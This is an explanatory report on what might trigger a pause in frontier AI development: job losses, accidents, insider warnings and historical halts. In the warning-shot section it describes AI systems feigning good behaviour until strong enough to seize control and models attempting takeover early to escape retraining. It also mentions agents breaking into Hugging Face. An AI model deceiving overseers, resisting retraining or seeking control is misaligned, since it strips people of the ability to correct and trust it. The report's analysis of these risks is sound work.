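# Political triggers for a pause in frontier AI development

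## What a pause in frontier AI development means and what could set one off

A pause in frontier AI development is a temporary or open-ended halt to building AI models more capable than the best that exist. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work on their successors. People can keep using existing models during a pause. Campaigners have called for a pause since 2023, and in 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed the milder step of slowing development.

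### How companies build a frontier model

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their models in stages. They gather text, images and other data from the internet and use it to pre-train a neural network. The network makes predictions, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections whenever it gets one wrong. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts. In post-training, developers reward the model for good answers, penalise bad ones and test it until it behaves as they want. Then they connect it to a chat window, web search and other software, and sell access. Answering each customer's question takes more computing, called inference.

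Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so researchers continually test new ideas on small models before using the successful ones in the large training run. A rule can stop the large run without stopping these experiments, which causes much confusion about what a pause would do.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run as of mid-2026, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The compute stock is all the AI chips installed and usable at a given time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock in early 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025.

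Algorithmic progress means better methods that reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. If one team uses 10²⁶ operations to build a model and another matches it a year later with 10²⁵, methods have become ten times more efficient.

AI research automation means using AI systems to do some or all of the work of designing, coding and testing new AI systems. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, though people still chose which problems to work on. If AI systems also took over choosing the problems, the result would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones.

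### Four kinds of halt

People use the word "pause" for at least four different measures.

| Measure | What stops | What continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on training above a compute threshold | Any single training run larger than the legal limit | Smaller runs, experiments, work on better methods, chip production, use of existing models |
| Halt to all capability research | Large runs, small experiments and the search for better methods | Use of existing models, chip production, and safety research so far as anyone can separate it from the rest |
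| Data centre moratorium | Construction of new data centres in the area that adopts it | Training and research on installed chips, construction everywhere else |
| Pacing | Nothing outright | Training, research and sales, at a slower rate and with more checks |

The threshold appeals to regulators because they can count operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) supports it, arguing that tests for dangerous capabilities miss any danger nobody thought to test for, while a limit on compute applies before the model exists. The paper proposes enforcing the limit through caps built into the chips, a register of where chips go, and export controls.

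The effect of a compute limit depends heavily on where it is set. Regulatory proposals often put their first threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and crossing it usually brings closer scrutiny, not a ban. Grok 4's training run was about fifty times larger. A ban at 10²⁵ would therefore stop companies from repeating training runs they have already done, whereas a ban just above the largest existing run would let them keep making models of the present size and improving them by other means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to two of those means, post-training and extra compute at the time of use, and a limit that counted only pre-training would miss both. Better algorithms also make any fixed limit less effective over time, as Al Ramiah and colleagues concede. They want an expert panel to keep revising it.

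Another objection concerns enforcement. At a conference in November 2026, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in frontier training, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel*.

A halt to all capability research would close the gaps that a threshold leaves, but inspectors would find it much harder to verify. Anthropic considers even training runs far easier to hide than missile silos, and an experiment on a few dozen chips must be easier still. In November 2026, the company put off pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks while smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). UA.News called this a pause in its headline, but it would not count as one if the word meant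 a halt to all capability research.

A data centre moratorium can slow the growth of the compute stock, but it does not stop any training run already under way. If it lasts and covers enough territory, companies will have fewer chips to train on some years later than they otherwise would. A town or county that adopts one may have no view on frontier models, and a company it turns away can apply to the next county.

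Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier models without stopping it. The best-known definition comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He wrote that pacing makes sure companies take enough time to align their models (get them to pursue the aims their developers intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm this. It does not halt training or technical progress. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed laws to slow it. So a supporter of pacing may well oppose a pause.

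Anthropic argues that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The conditions for lifting it matter because chips that accumulate unused for training during a pause could allow a sudden jump in capability afterwards, a problem known as compute overhang.

### The open letter of March 2023

The first prominent call for a pause left most of those terms open. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute on 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors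 to enforce. The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, said they did not want a pause on AI development in general. They cited the restraint shown on human cloning and human germline modification as precedents.

No leading company stopped. Six months later, Albergotti (2023) noted in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, said in June that he had never thought anyone would agree and had wanted to put his view on record (Fortune, 2023). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google to warn about AI, had declined to support the letter because he expected the research to go ahead in China if it stopped in America.

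Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the effort, blamed competition between companies but still considered the letter a success because it brought the worry into the mainstream, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed*. Amodei later judged it less favorably, writing that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones and that nobody could say what to do with the extra time.

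The Future of Life Institute made another, broader demand in September 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in every area, until the work has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can proceed safely. The statement has more than 134,000 signatures.

### Why agreement is not enough

Public opinion was not the main obstacle to a pause in 2023. YouGov, a polling firm, found that around 60% of Americans favoured a six-month pause. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 51% favoured pausing the development of large AI systems, but only 4% of respondents picked AI as the likeliest cause of human extinction. Support for a pause may have been weak, since respondents gave up nothing by agreeing to one in a poll.

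Political scientists use the word salience for how much an issue matters to people when they decide how to vote, whom to give money to or whether to protest. If many people agree with a policy but don't base their vote on it, a politician loses little by ignoring them. But salience can rise quickly when something threatens a programme for which people have a latent concern. Few Americans name Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, as the country's most important problem, yet many would soon complain to a politician who proposed abolishing it.

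In this report, a trigger is an event or condition that turns latent concern about AI into enough political pressure to impose a pause. The 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant had a similar effect for opponents of nuclear power in Germany, which closed its last reactors in 2023.

### The candidate triggers

Of the possible triggers, job losses would affect the most people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says general-purpose AI will probably automate a wide range of office work, while economists disagree on whether new jobs will make up for those lost.

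Accidents work differently, since a single one can fill the news for weeks. Safety researchers use the term "warning shot" for an accident or near miss that is serious enough to alarm people but small enough to leave time to act. Warnings from employees can have a similar effect, because employees see systems that the public does not. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development.

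Other grievances concern everyday life. People who live near data centres worry about their electricity bills, their water and the noise. The AI chips that Epoch AI had counted by early 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, excluding the overheads of servers and buildings. Parents worry about what chatbots do to children. These concerns don't depend on any theory about superintelligence, so they may lead to remedies that don't affect frontier training, such as an age limit or a different electricity tariff.

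Rivalry between states could make a pause more or less likely. By September 2026 President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. But a government that feared a rival's superintelligence enough might accept a halt at home if the rival also halted.

These triggers can influence a government through three political routes. In the general worries route, people angry about jobs, children, deepfakes and privacy form a coalition broad enough to force restrictions, and hardly anyone in it needs to believe that AI could kill everyone. Similar public unease held back genetically modified crops in Europe. But such a coalition may object to the deployment of AI and care little about its development. Companies could then keep building stronger models for internal use while the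 law restricted the ones they sell.

Concern about existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently takes control from it, could lead to a pause more directly. A government might come to see the AI itself as the threat after a warning shot, or because a president becomes frightened. The effect of a warning shot depends largely on how people interpret it. After a cyberattack by AI agents, officials may blame terrorists, a foreign power or careless engineering, and any of these explanations can become an argument for building stronger AI at home.

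The national security case for a pause rests on the belief that a superintelligent system would endanger the state no matter who built it, even one of the state's own companies. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for restraint on security grounds in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting their missile defences. But this reasoning is fragile, because if officials doubt that they could detect a secret project in China, the same belief gives them a reason to build the system first.

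As officials learn more about superintelligence, a pause could become less likely before it becomes more likely. A government that gives superintelligence little thought can still pause in response to voters' ordinary worries, and one that fully grasps the danger may seek a treaty. But a government that understands the technology's power better than its risks is likely to race to develop it.

People disagree about whether job losses or accidents will make AI a voting issue, and whether that will happen before AI systems take over AI research. They also disagree about whether public anger would lead to a pause that covers frontier development, and whether such a pause could last long enough to be useful despite growing stocks of chips, better algorithms and the temptation to cheat.

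## The case that job losses will force a pause

Mass unemployment would give people a reason to fight AI even if they had never heard of existential risk. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) build a political strategy on this in *Automation and its Discontents*. They start from the view that humanity may need a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research to survive, and argue that the labour movement could create enough political force to pass a ban and keep it enforced.

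### From layoffs to a ban

The process begins when AI can replace workers in many sectors at once and employers adopt it quickly. Fast replacement causes unemployment in the short run, whatever automation does to employment in the long run, because people need time to find new jobs and more time to retrain if their skills are obsolete. Some people won't retrain. For example, a laid-off translator who expects AI to take the next occupation too has little reason to spend two years learning it. Sterri and Skjelbred call this anticipatory helplessness.

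People in that position get angry, and unions turn the anger into demands. Employers' organisations and small business owners may join them if AI threatens their businesses too. Sterri and Skjelbred expect the movement to cross borders, since labour movements are larger than the elite that works on AI safety and better placed to coordinate. Workers in countries that AI has barely touched can foresee job losses and join early. Governments everywhere then face the same demand, and they sign and enforce a global ban on frontier research. The ban freezes AI at a level where it cannot threaten more jobs and, as a by-product, protects against existential risk.

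Sterri and Skjelbred prefer this route to waiting for an accident, partly because a company can describe an accident as a glitch and promise to fix it, which would be harder to do with mass redundancies.

The last step, from anger about jobs to a ban on research, is the weakest. A pause leaves existing models in use, so it does nothing for people who have already lost their jobs to them. The workers with a direct interest in stopping frontier research are those who still have jobs and expect to lose them to the next model. Sterri and Skjelbred allow that a rational expectation of widespread automation could start the movement, and their argument is stronger if it rests on that expectation.

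### Why the shock has to be fast

Sterri and Skjelbred think the movement might never form if the same number of people lost their jobs over twenty years. New sectors would have time to absorb some of the unemployed, and governments could manage the rest with small concessions. Workers who lose their jobs one at a time may also blame themselves for not learning new skills, and so never see that they share a grievance.

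Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, points out in *Will the AI backlash spill into the streets?* that Hollywood workers, car workers and dockworkers have all recently gone on strike at least partly over automation. The strikes happened at different times and did not grow into a larger movement.

Sterri and Skjelbred argue that labour protections, taxes on AI deployment and a universal basic income might prevent workers from mobilising, because they would reduce the suffering that automation causes. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. They conclude that, because speed matters, people who want a ban may have to oppose such measures in the short run and even support faster automation.

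The obvious objection is that nobody may cause serious harm, or even allow it, to prevent a catastrophe that might never happen. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that the strategy is "ethically dubious", but reply that society generally lets firms replace workers with machines, given due notice, because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. They consider the strategy much better than allowing accidents in order to frighten people, which they see as closer to terrorism.

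The reply is only partly convincing. The usual defence of automation applies to a firm that wants to produce more cheaply, but not obviously to a campaigner who wants workers to suffer so that they will revolt, and who plans to stop the technology before all the promised benefits arrive.

Relying on job losses to force a pause also has practical problems. Rapid unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make an international ban harder to negotiate, and it could increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent the layoffs would also struggle to win workers' trust. In an academic journal article, Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that some advocates could speed up automation while others built the coalition, but they admit that the plan might defeat itself if the public found out.

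### Whether the backlash would come in time

One objection is that AI systems could become dangerous long before employers have adopted them widely enough to cause mass unemployment. A hospital or a bank may take years to reorganise its work around a new model, while the model's developer is already training the next one. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that frontier models cost so much that investors will stop funding them unless they expect a profit. Companies must therefore keep releasing products that sell, so rapid automation may well come before any model threatens humanity's survival.

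But investors only need to expect a profit, and an AI company can make a lot of money from software that makes employees faster without replacing many of them. It can also use its best model for its own research before selling that model to anyone.

Sterri and Skjelbred weaken their reply elsewhere in the paper. When they argue against banning only the deployment of AI, they warn that patient investors would keep funding research while waiting for the ban to end. If investors would pay for years of research without deployment, their need for profit can't guarantee that the layoffs come first.

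### What would turn anxiety into a backlash

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay from Free Systems, the political scientist Andy Hall predicts a backlash in the United States if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. He defines a backlash as concrete demands for punitive policies, which he distinguishes from anxiety about AI.

The figure has some basis, although Hall calls it arbitrary. Recent estimates suggest that the party in power loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, and a two-point swing would have changed the result of the 2024 presidential election. The second condition may be harder to meet, since neither the government nor the companies can yet measure precisely how many job losses AI has caused.

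The anger could be unusually intense because the economy might be growing while AI eliminates jobs. In an ordinary recession, the rich lose money too. In this case, voters would see a boom that excluded them, and Hall thinks they might stop it.

Hall, though, expects them to demand a ban on using AI in particular sectors, a right for workers to veto automation, much heavier taxes and some kind of intervention against the largest AI companies. He does not list a halt to frontier training. He also fears that politicians in a crisis will adopt whatever policy is most readily available, so the outcome may depend on what campaigners have drafted beforehand.

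Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks a much smaller event could start the process. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics* (2025), he argues that the first national headline about AI taking jobs could make politicians turn to policies they have already prepared. They might negotiate job guarantees, slow adoption through oversight requirements or ban AI from certain tasks. They could also withdraw the help that lets AI companies grow fast, such as quick permits and support for new power plants, perhaps before many people had lost their jobs.

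That last option would affect frontier development most, and it does not depend on a new theory of AI risk. Senator Bernie Sanders has already taken a similar path. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) recounts that he released a report in October 2025 warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, and that a few months later he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a federal data centre moratorium.

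Leicht sees a danger for safety advocates, because voters care so much about jobs that the issue could crowd other AI concerns, including the risk of catastrophe, out of the debate. Advocates who ally with unions may gain a mass movement, but they will find it harder to work with politicians who favour the technology. Those who stay neutral may find that no party cares enough to spend political capital on their proposals.

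### The Luddites and the automation scare of the 1960s

English textile workers in the early 1800s experienced roughly the shock that Sterri and Skjelbred describe. Machines eliminated skilled jobs, and the workers known as Luddites rioted and killed a factory owner. Parliament sent about 12,000 troops and the authorities executed more than a dozen people, according to Weinberg, and the machines stayed in use.

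Few of those workers could vote, so a modern government might respond differently. Leicht notes that their cause contributed to a broader movement of trade unions and, eventually, the Labour Party. But Hall estimates that the political adjustment to the Industrial Revolution took most of a century, and a pause in frontier AI would have to come much sooner.

Americans had a milder scare in the early 1960s, when unemployment stayed high after a recession and many people blamed automation. In March 1964, President Johnson asked Congress for a national commission on automation. He wanted to encourage progress while making sure it did not impose "too great a hardship on individual workers". Unemployment was around 5% when he signed the law creating the commission that August and 3.8% when the commission reported in February 1966, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014).

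*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, recommended public jobs for the long-term unemployed, an income floor for families and help for people who wanted to leave declining areas. The commission's members included Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers, and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. Its chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote in an introduction outside the official report that there should be "no thought of deliberately slowing down the rate of technological advancement".

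Sterri and Skjelbred could fairly reply that the 1960s lacked the shock their argument requires. Tax cuts and other fiscal policies helped reduce unemployment, and the feared wave of job losses never came. The episode is still some evidence against their argument, because a leading trade unionist who had a chance to call for slower technology instead endorsed a programme of jobs and income support.

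### Whether the pressure would last

Beatrice Magistro, who studies AI governance at Northeastern University, and her co-authors warn in *The Coming AI Backlash* (Foreign Affairs, October 2025) that pressure on governments could fade even as unemployment rises. They apply an idea that social scientists call time inconsistency, which means that a promise that serves someone's interests today may not serve them when the time comes to keep it.

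Before a technology spreads, the people who stand to gain from it need political support, so they promise to compensate the losers. Once it has spread, reversing it costs too much, and the winners are powerful enough to ignore the losers. For example, governments did little to retrain workers after trade eliminated manufacturing jobs in rich countries.

Workers may also lose their main source of leverage, the strike, which works because the employer needs the strikers. Leicht points out in *AI & Jobs: Two Phases of Automation* that if AI agents can do most jobs more cheaply, people lose the political power that comes from being able to withdraw their labour.

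People who lost their jobs would still have their votes. Hall cites research suggesting that people judge the economy by what happens to their neighbours and others like them, so one redundancy can change the votes of several people who still have jobs.

Waiting until the employment crisis is undeniable is a strategy with a serious problem, because by then AI companies may be richer and employers may depend on their products. The best moment to demand a pause would come earlier, when many workers expect to lose their jobs but most still have them.

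### Why voters would demand a halt

A worker who fears automation could ask for benefits, retraining, a tax on AI companies or limits on how employers use AI. But if promises of compensation tend to fail, a sensible worker won't rely on them and has reason to prefer preventing the job losses. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs: Politics without Policy* (2025) that a government could stop paying a basic income once people had lost their economic leverage.

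Money also cannot replace everything that a job provides. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and found that a fifth of workers would keep their jobs even if offered a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. Jacobs, of the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, adds that welfare payments have not stopped workers displaced by earlier technology from drifting towards populist parties. Yet most respondents would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, which suggests that generous benefits could satisfy many people.

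The best support for the view that job losses will force a pause comes from a Spanish survey. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) found that workers who worried about technology in their workplace were much more likely to want its adoption slowed, but no more likely to want higher unemployment benefits or social spending. To test whether worry caused the difference, the researchers asked a random group neutral questions about technology at work before asking about policy. This raised support for slowing adoption and left support for redistribution much the same.

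But worried workers were a minority. Among respondents who had not answered those questions first, fewer than 5% wanted slower adoption and 66% wanted it faster. The survey also predates ChatGPT and was about the use of technology at work, so it is weak evidence of attitudes to frontier research.

In November 2023, Magistro and her co-authors showed 6,000 Americans and Canadians scenarios in which AI or offshoring changed jobs and prices, and asked which responses they supported. Retraining had the most support, followed by regulation and then social spending. The researchers did not offer a halt as an option, so the survey did not measure support for one.

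Their results do show how easily anger about AI could turn against immigrants. Republicans favoured immigration restrictions above every other response, including retraining. A government can deport people without passing a new law, and voters may find it easier to blame foreigners than a technology.

Politicians have shown little interest in halting AI or compensating the workers it harms. Chueri and Törnberg used a language model to classify 5,317 speeches about AI and work from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% involved promoting or investing in AI, 21.8% regulation or restriction, 20.6% training and only 2.3% compensation. The restriction category includes robot taxes and limits on workplace surveillance as well as moratoria. Only the radical left consistently put restriction first. Radical-right parties, which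 often attract workers at risk of automation, mostly described AI as an opportunity.

Limits on how AI is used are probably the strongest alternative to a pause. They protect jobs that existing models threaten, which a pause would not, and a single country can adopt them without a treaty. In June, Brookings (2026), a Washington research institute, sorted the growing number of American proposals into categories, and the one it called "brakes" consisted of guardrails on AI-driven automation.

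Leicht argues that competition from countries and firms without such limits would keep growing, and Sterri and Skjelbred add that the temptation to lift the limits would increase as unreleased models improved. Workers who accepted this reasoning might conclude that they had to stop the research itself.

PauseAI, a campaign group, is trying to persuade them. Its campaign *AI is not just coming for your job* begins with layoffs, then argues that the same companies are racing to build systems that surpass humans at everything and that nobody knows how to control. The group is seeking allies among unions, students, parents, health workers and artists, and it wants a pause on the most dangerous systems until their builders can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe. Unlike Sterri and Skjelbred's strategy, the campaign does not require anyone to let unemployment rise first. But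 people who join because of their jobs would have to accept a further argument about superintelligence, and a union that wins strong limits on automation may see no need to go that far.

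## The case that accidents and insiders' warnings will force a pause

Sterri and Skjelbred proposed relying on job losses instead of an earlier plan, which was to wait for an AI accident and use the alarm to win a ban. That plan comes from the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), whose *AI Survival Stories* describes four ways humanity could survive AI: the science could stall, humanity could ban the dangerous research, powerful systems could turn out to have harmless goals, or people could reliably detect and disable the systems that don't. The philosophers consider accidents one of the most plausible routes to a ban.

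### How an accident could lead to a ban

A ban faces three obstacles. Many people don't believe that AI threatens humanity, companies and governments want its benefits, and every developer expects its rivals to carry on if it stops. An accident could persuade the doubters. It could also help rivals agree on what to prohibit by giving them a Schelling point, an obvious choice they could all settle on, such as the capability that caused the damage. Companies and governments would still be tempted to build stronger systems.

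A bigger accident would be more likely to lead to a ban, but it is less likely to happen. Suppose a minor accident has a 50% chance of happening and a 2% chance of leading to a ban if it does, while a major one has a 2% chance of happening and a 50% chance of leading to a ban. Each adds about one percentage point to the chance of a ban. Nobody has good estimates of the real probabilities.

The argument's most uncomfortable implication is that safety researchers who prevent small accidents may also be making a ban less likely. In a hypothetical case, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030, and nobody restricts AI research. Some years later, a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have acted in time. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne don't conclude that anyone should let a particular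 accident happen, since preventing it spares its victims and may hardly change the odds of a ban. They want campaigners to work on "accident leveraging", which means preparing to use an accident or near miss to win a ban, and to hold the whole industry responsible instead of a few careless companies.

At least one AI company's chief executive seems to think similarly. NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that the executive privately told Russell, a computer scientist, that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell added that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would stop if everyone else agreed to. The first remark is second-hand and anonymous, and the second is hard to reconcile with Amodei's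 description of a pause as undesirable. But if executives really are waiting for each other, an accident would only have to get them to agree to stop.

### What a warning shot has to be like

To serve as a warning shot, an accident must be alarming but survivable, and people must believe that AI caused it and doubt that the developer can simply fix the fault. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that the event should be sudden and unexpected, that it should turn people against AI development, and that somebody should have a policy ready.

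Accidents frighten people more by disrupting daily life than by causing technical damage. In 2015, hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little impression outside the security profession. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved.

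A survivable accident can still come too late to force a pause. A severe pandemic that someone engineered with AI could overwhelm governments while barely slowing the AI companies. Its origin would also be hard to trace. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and here investigators would have to show both that a person made the virus and that an AI model was essential to making it. The company might not have kept the conversations, or the culprit might have split the work among several accounts or used a model that runs on private computers.

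Even an accident that plainly involves AI may look fixable. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to particular wires and a leaky coolant line, and redesigned the spacecraft. AI developers can't do this, according to *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that calls for a halt. Instead, they retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. That is a good reason to worry, but it weakens the political effect of an accident, because a retrained model that behaves well for a month looks repaired to outsiders.

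People may also respond to an accident by wanting more AI. After Anthropic disrupted a largely autonomous hacking campaign in 2025, the company argued that the abilities the hackers had misused also made its model crucial for cyber defence. Generals who see AI-guided drones defeat a larger force will probably want to buy similar drones.

### Whether a warning would come in time

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that many accidents would be the right size to prompt a pause. Companies can pass off a small accident as a glitch, and governments might no longer be able to control the technology after one that nearly killed everyone. Several smaller accidents might have the same effect as one large one, but people can also get used to them.

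The range may be empty if dangerous systems hide that they are dangerous. An AI system that wanted to take control would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, a pattern the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes that any warning shot will almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and that people may learn the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist tricked a model into helping make a bioweapon, companies could say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

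*Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the assumption that a dangerous system would wait until it was likely to succeed. Developers replace their models often, so a model that expected to lose its goals in the next round of training might make a clumsy attempt early. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, and one could overestimate its chances. Both possibilities make visible failures more likely than early safety researchers assumed, but they don't show that the most dangerous system will be among those that fail visibly. Readers later suggested that the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the kind of event the essay described.

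The moral objection to letting layoffs happen also applies to accidents, and Sterri and Skjelbred think it is stronger there. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they support neither causing nor allowing accidents. In their view, someone allows harm in the morally relevant sense when they would ordinarily be expected to help and know they could have prevented the harm. Campaigners who prepare for an accident they can't foresee are not allowing harm in this sense.

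This answers the charge about campaigning, but their original paper also suggests that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer letting companies release models freely and pay for the damage afterwards, partly because licensing would prevent more accidents. Anyone who chose the weaker rule for that reason would be accepting extra victims for the sake of a ban.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that job losses would be more likely than accidents to force a pause. They point out that unhappy workers in America have little influence over Chinese policy. A country that kept developing AI would also grow faster than those that stopped. But an accident in one country may not persuade another government to pause either, unless that government believes its own systems could fail in the same way.

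### Who has to be convinced

*Warning shots*, an essay written after the Hugging Face break-in, argues that nobody has to die before governments will pause AI development. Politicians could wait for a disaster with most technologies because their own lives weren't at stake. According to the essay, a single AI failure could kill them too, so once they understand this they should treat the risk like the threat of war. The essay's best example is nuclear weapons, whose power governments grasped before anyone had detonated one. The example also counts against a pause, because the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament and then built tens of thousands of warheads.

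How people read an accident depends on what they already believe. The founder of PauseAI US writes in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that ChatGPT was a warning shot for someone who knew enough linguistics to see that a machine shouldn't yet have been able to talk like that. Most users just found it impressive. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* reports a study in which sceptics considered a hypothetical series of accidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. Their estimate of the risk rose only from 0.10% to 0.25%. They may have expected the public to react strongly and so reduce the remaining danger, in which case the result is weak evidence on whether such accidents would lead to a pause.

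A government's response to a disaster can depend more on what officials were already prepared to do than on the facts of the disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government were ready to propose one.

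Warnings from insiders avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to be hurt and employees can speak up about a model before its release. But the public has to take their word for a danger it can't see, and a warning without a proposal gives politicians nothing to vote on. Several reports in 2026 covered departing researchers. In one of them, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that the researcher had not said what anyone was supposed to do about the danger.

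### Three halts that did happen

Governments and scientists have stopped risky work before, in one case because of insiders and in two because of accidents.

| Halt | Trigger | Scope | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA | A warning from leading scientists, with no accident | Certain gene-splicing experiments, by voluntary agreement | July 1974 to February 1975, followed by strict guidelines |
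| Gain-of-function research | Mishaps at US government laboratories | New federal funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | October 2014 to December 2017 |
| German nuclear power | The Fukushima accident in Japan | The oldest reactors at first, then all 17 | March 2011 onwards, with the last closures in April 2023 |

The DNA moratorium began with a plan by Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. On a summer course in 1971, she mentioned that she meant to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor was horrified and contacted Berg, and she dropped the experiment. Two years later other researchers began cloning genes in bacteria. On 26 July 1974, Berg and colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to stop until an international conference had assessed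 the hazards. Many protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The conference met at Asilomar in California the following February and decided, though not unanimously, that work could resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its guidelines in July 1976.

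The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is the best precedent for a pause that insiders start. But Paul Berg and the colleagues who signed the letter calling for it ran their laboratories, so by signing they stopped their own experiments. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* can't halt a training run unless many of them refuse to work on it. The NIH also funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA research and could withhold grants from anyone who broke the rules, whereas frontier AI companies rely mostly on private money.

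Katja Grace's case study of the Asilomar conference notes that in 1974 gene splicing was only a few years old and hardly anyone had made money from it. But Stanford filed a patent on the basic techniques that November, in the middle of the moratorium, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). One of the inventors co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In the race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules. Homeland Security News Wire compares this history with AI and observes that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do.

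The 2014 pause is better evidence for the power of small accidents. That summer, dozens of workers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, the agency admitted it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with a deadly bird flu, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Nobody fell ill, and none of the mishaps involved gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to study it. But biologists had been arguing about that research since 2011, when two teams made bird flu spread between ferrets, and the mishaps gave critics of the research an opportunity to press their case.

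The White House needed no new law to pause gain-of-function research in 2014, because it could stop funding the work. It asked privately funded laboratories to pause voluntarily. The pause affected only around twenty projects, and the NIH soon let about half of them resume. Few people outside the field had anything to lose, whereas many people outside AI would lose something if frontier development paused.

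COVID-19 then killed at least 15 million people and raised the suspicion that a laboratory had caused it, but no global ban on gain-of-function research followed. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, the research continued with few restrictions around the world in August 2025, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. The earlier pause had followed three mishaps that killed nobody, so the number of deaths evidently mattered less than whether officials had an easy remedy and could agree on what had gone wrong.

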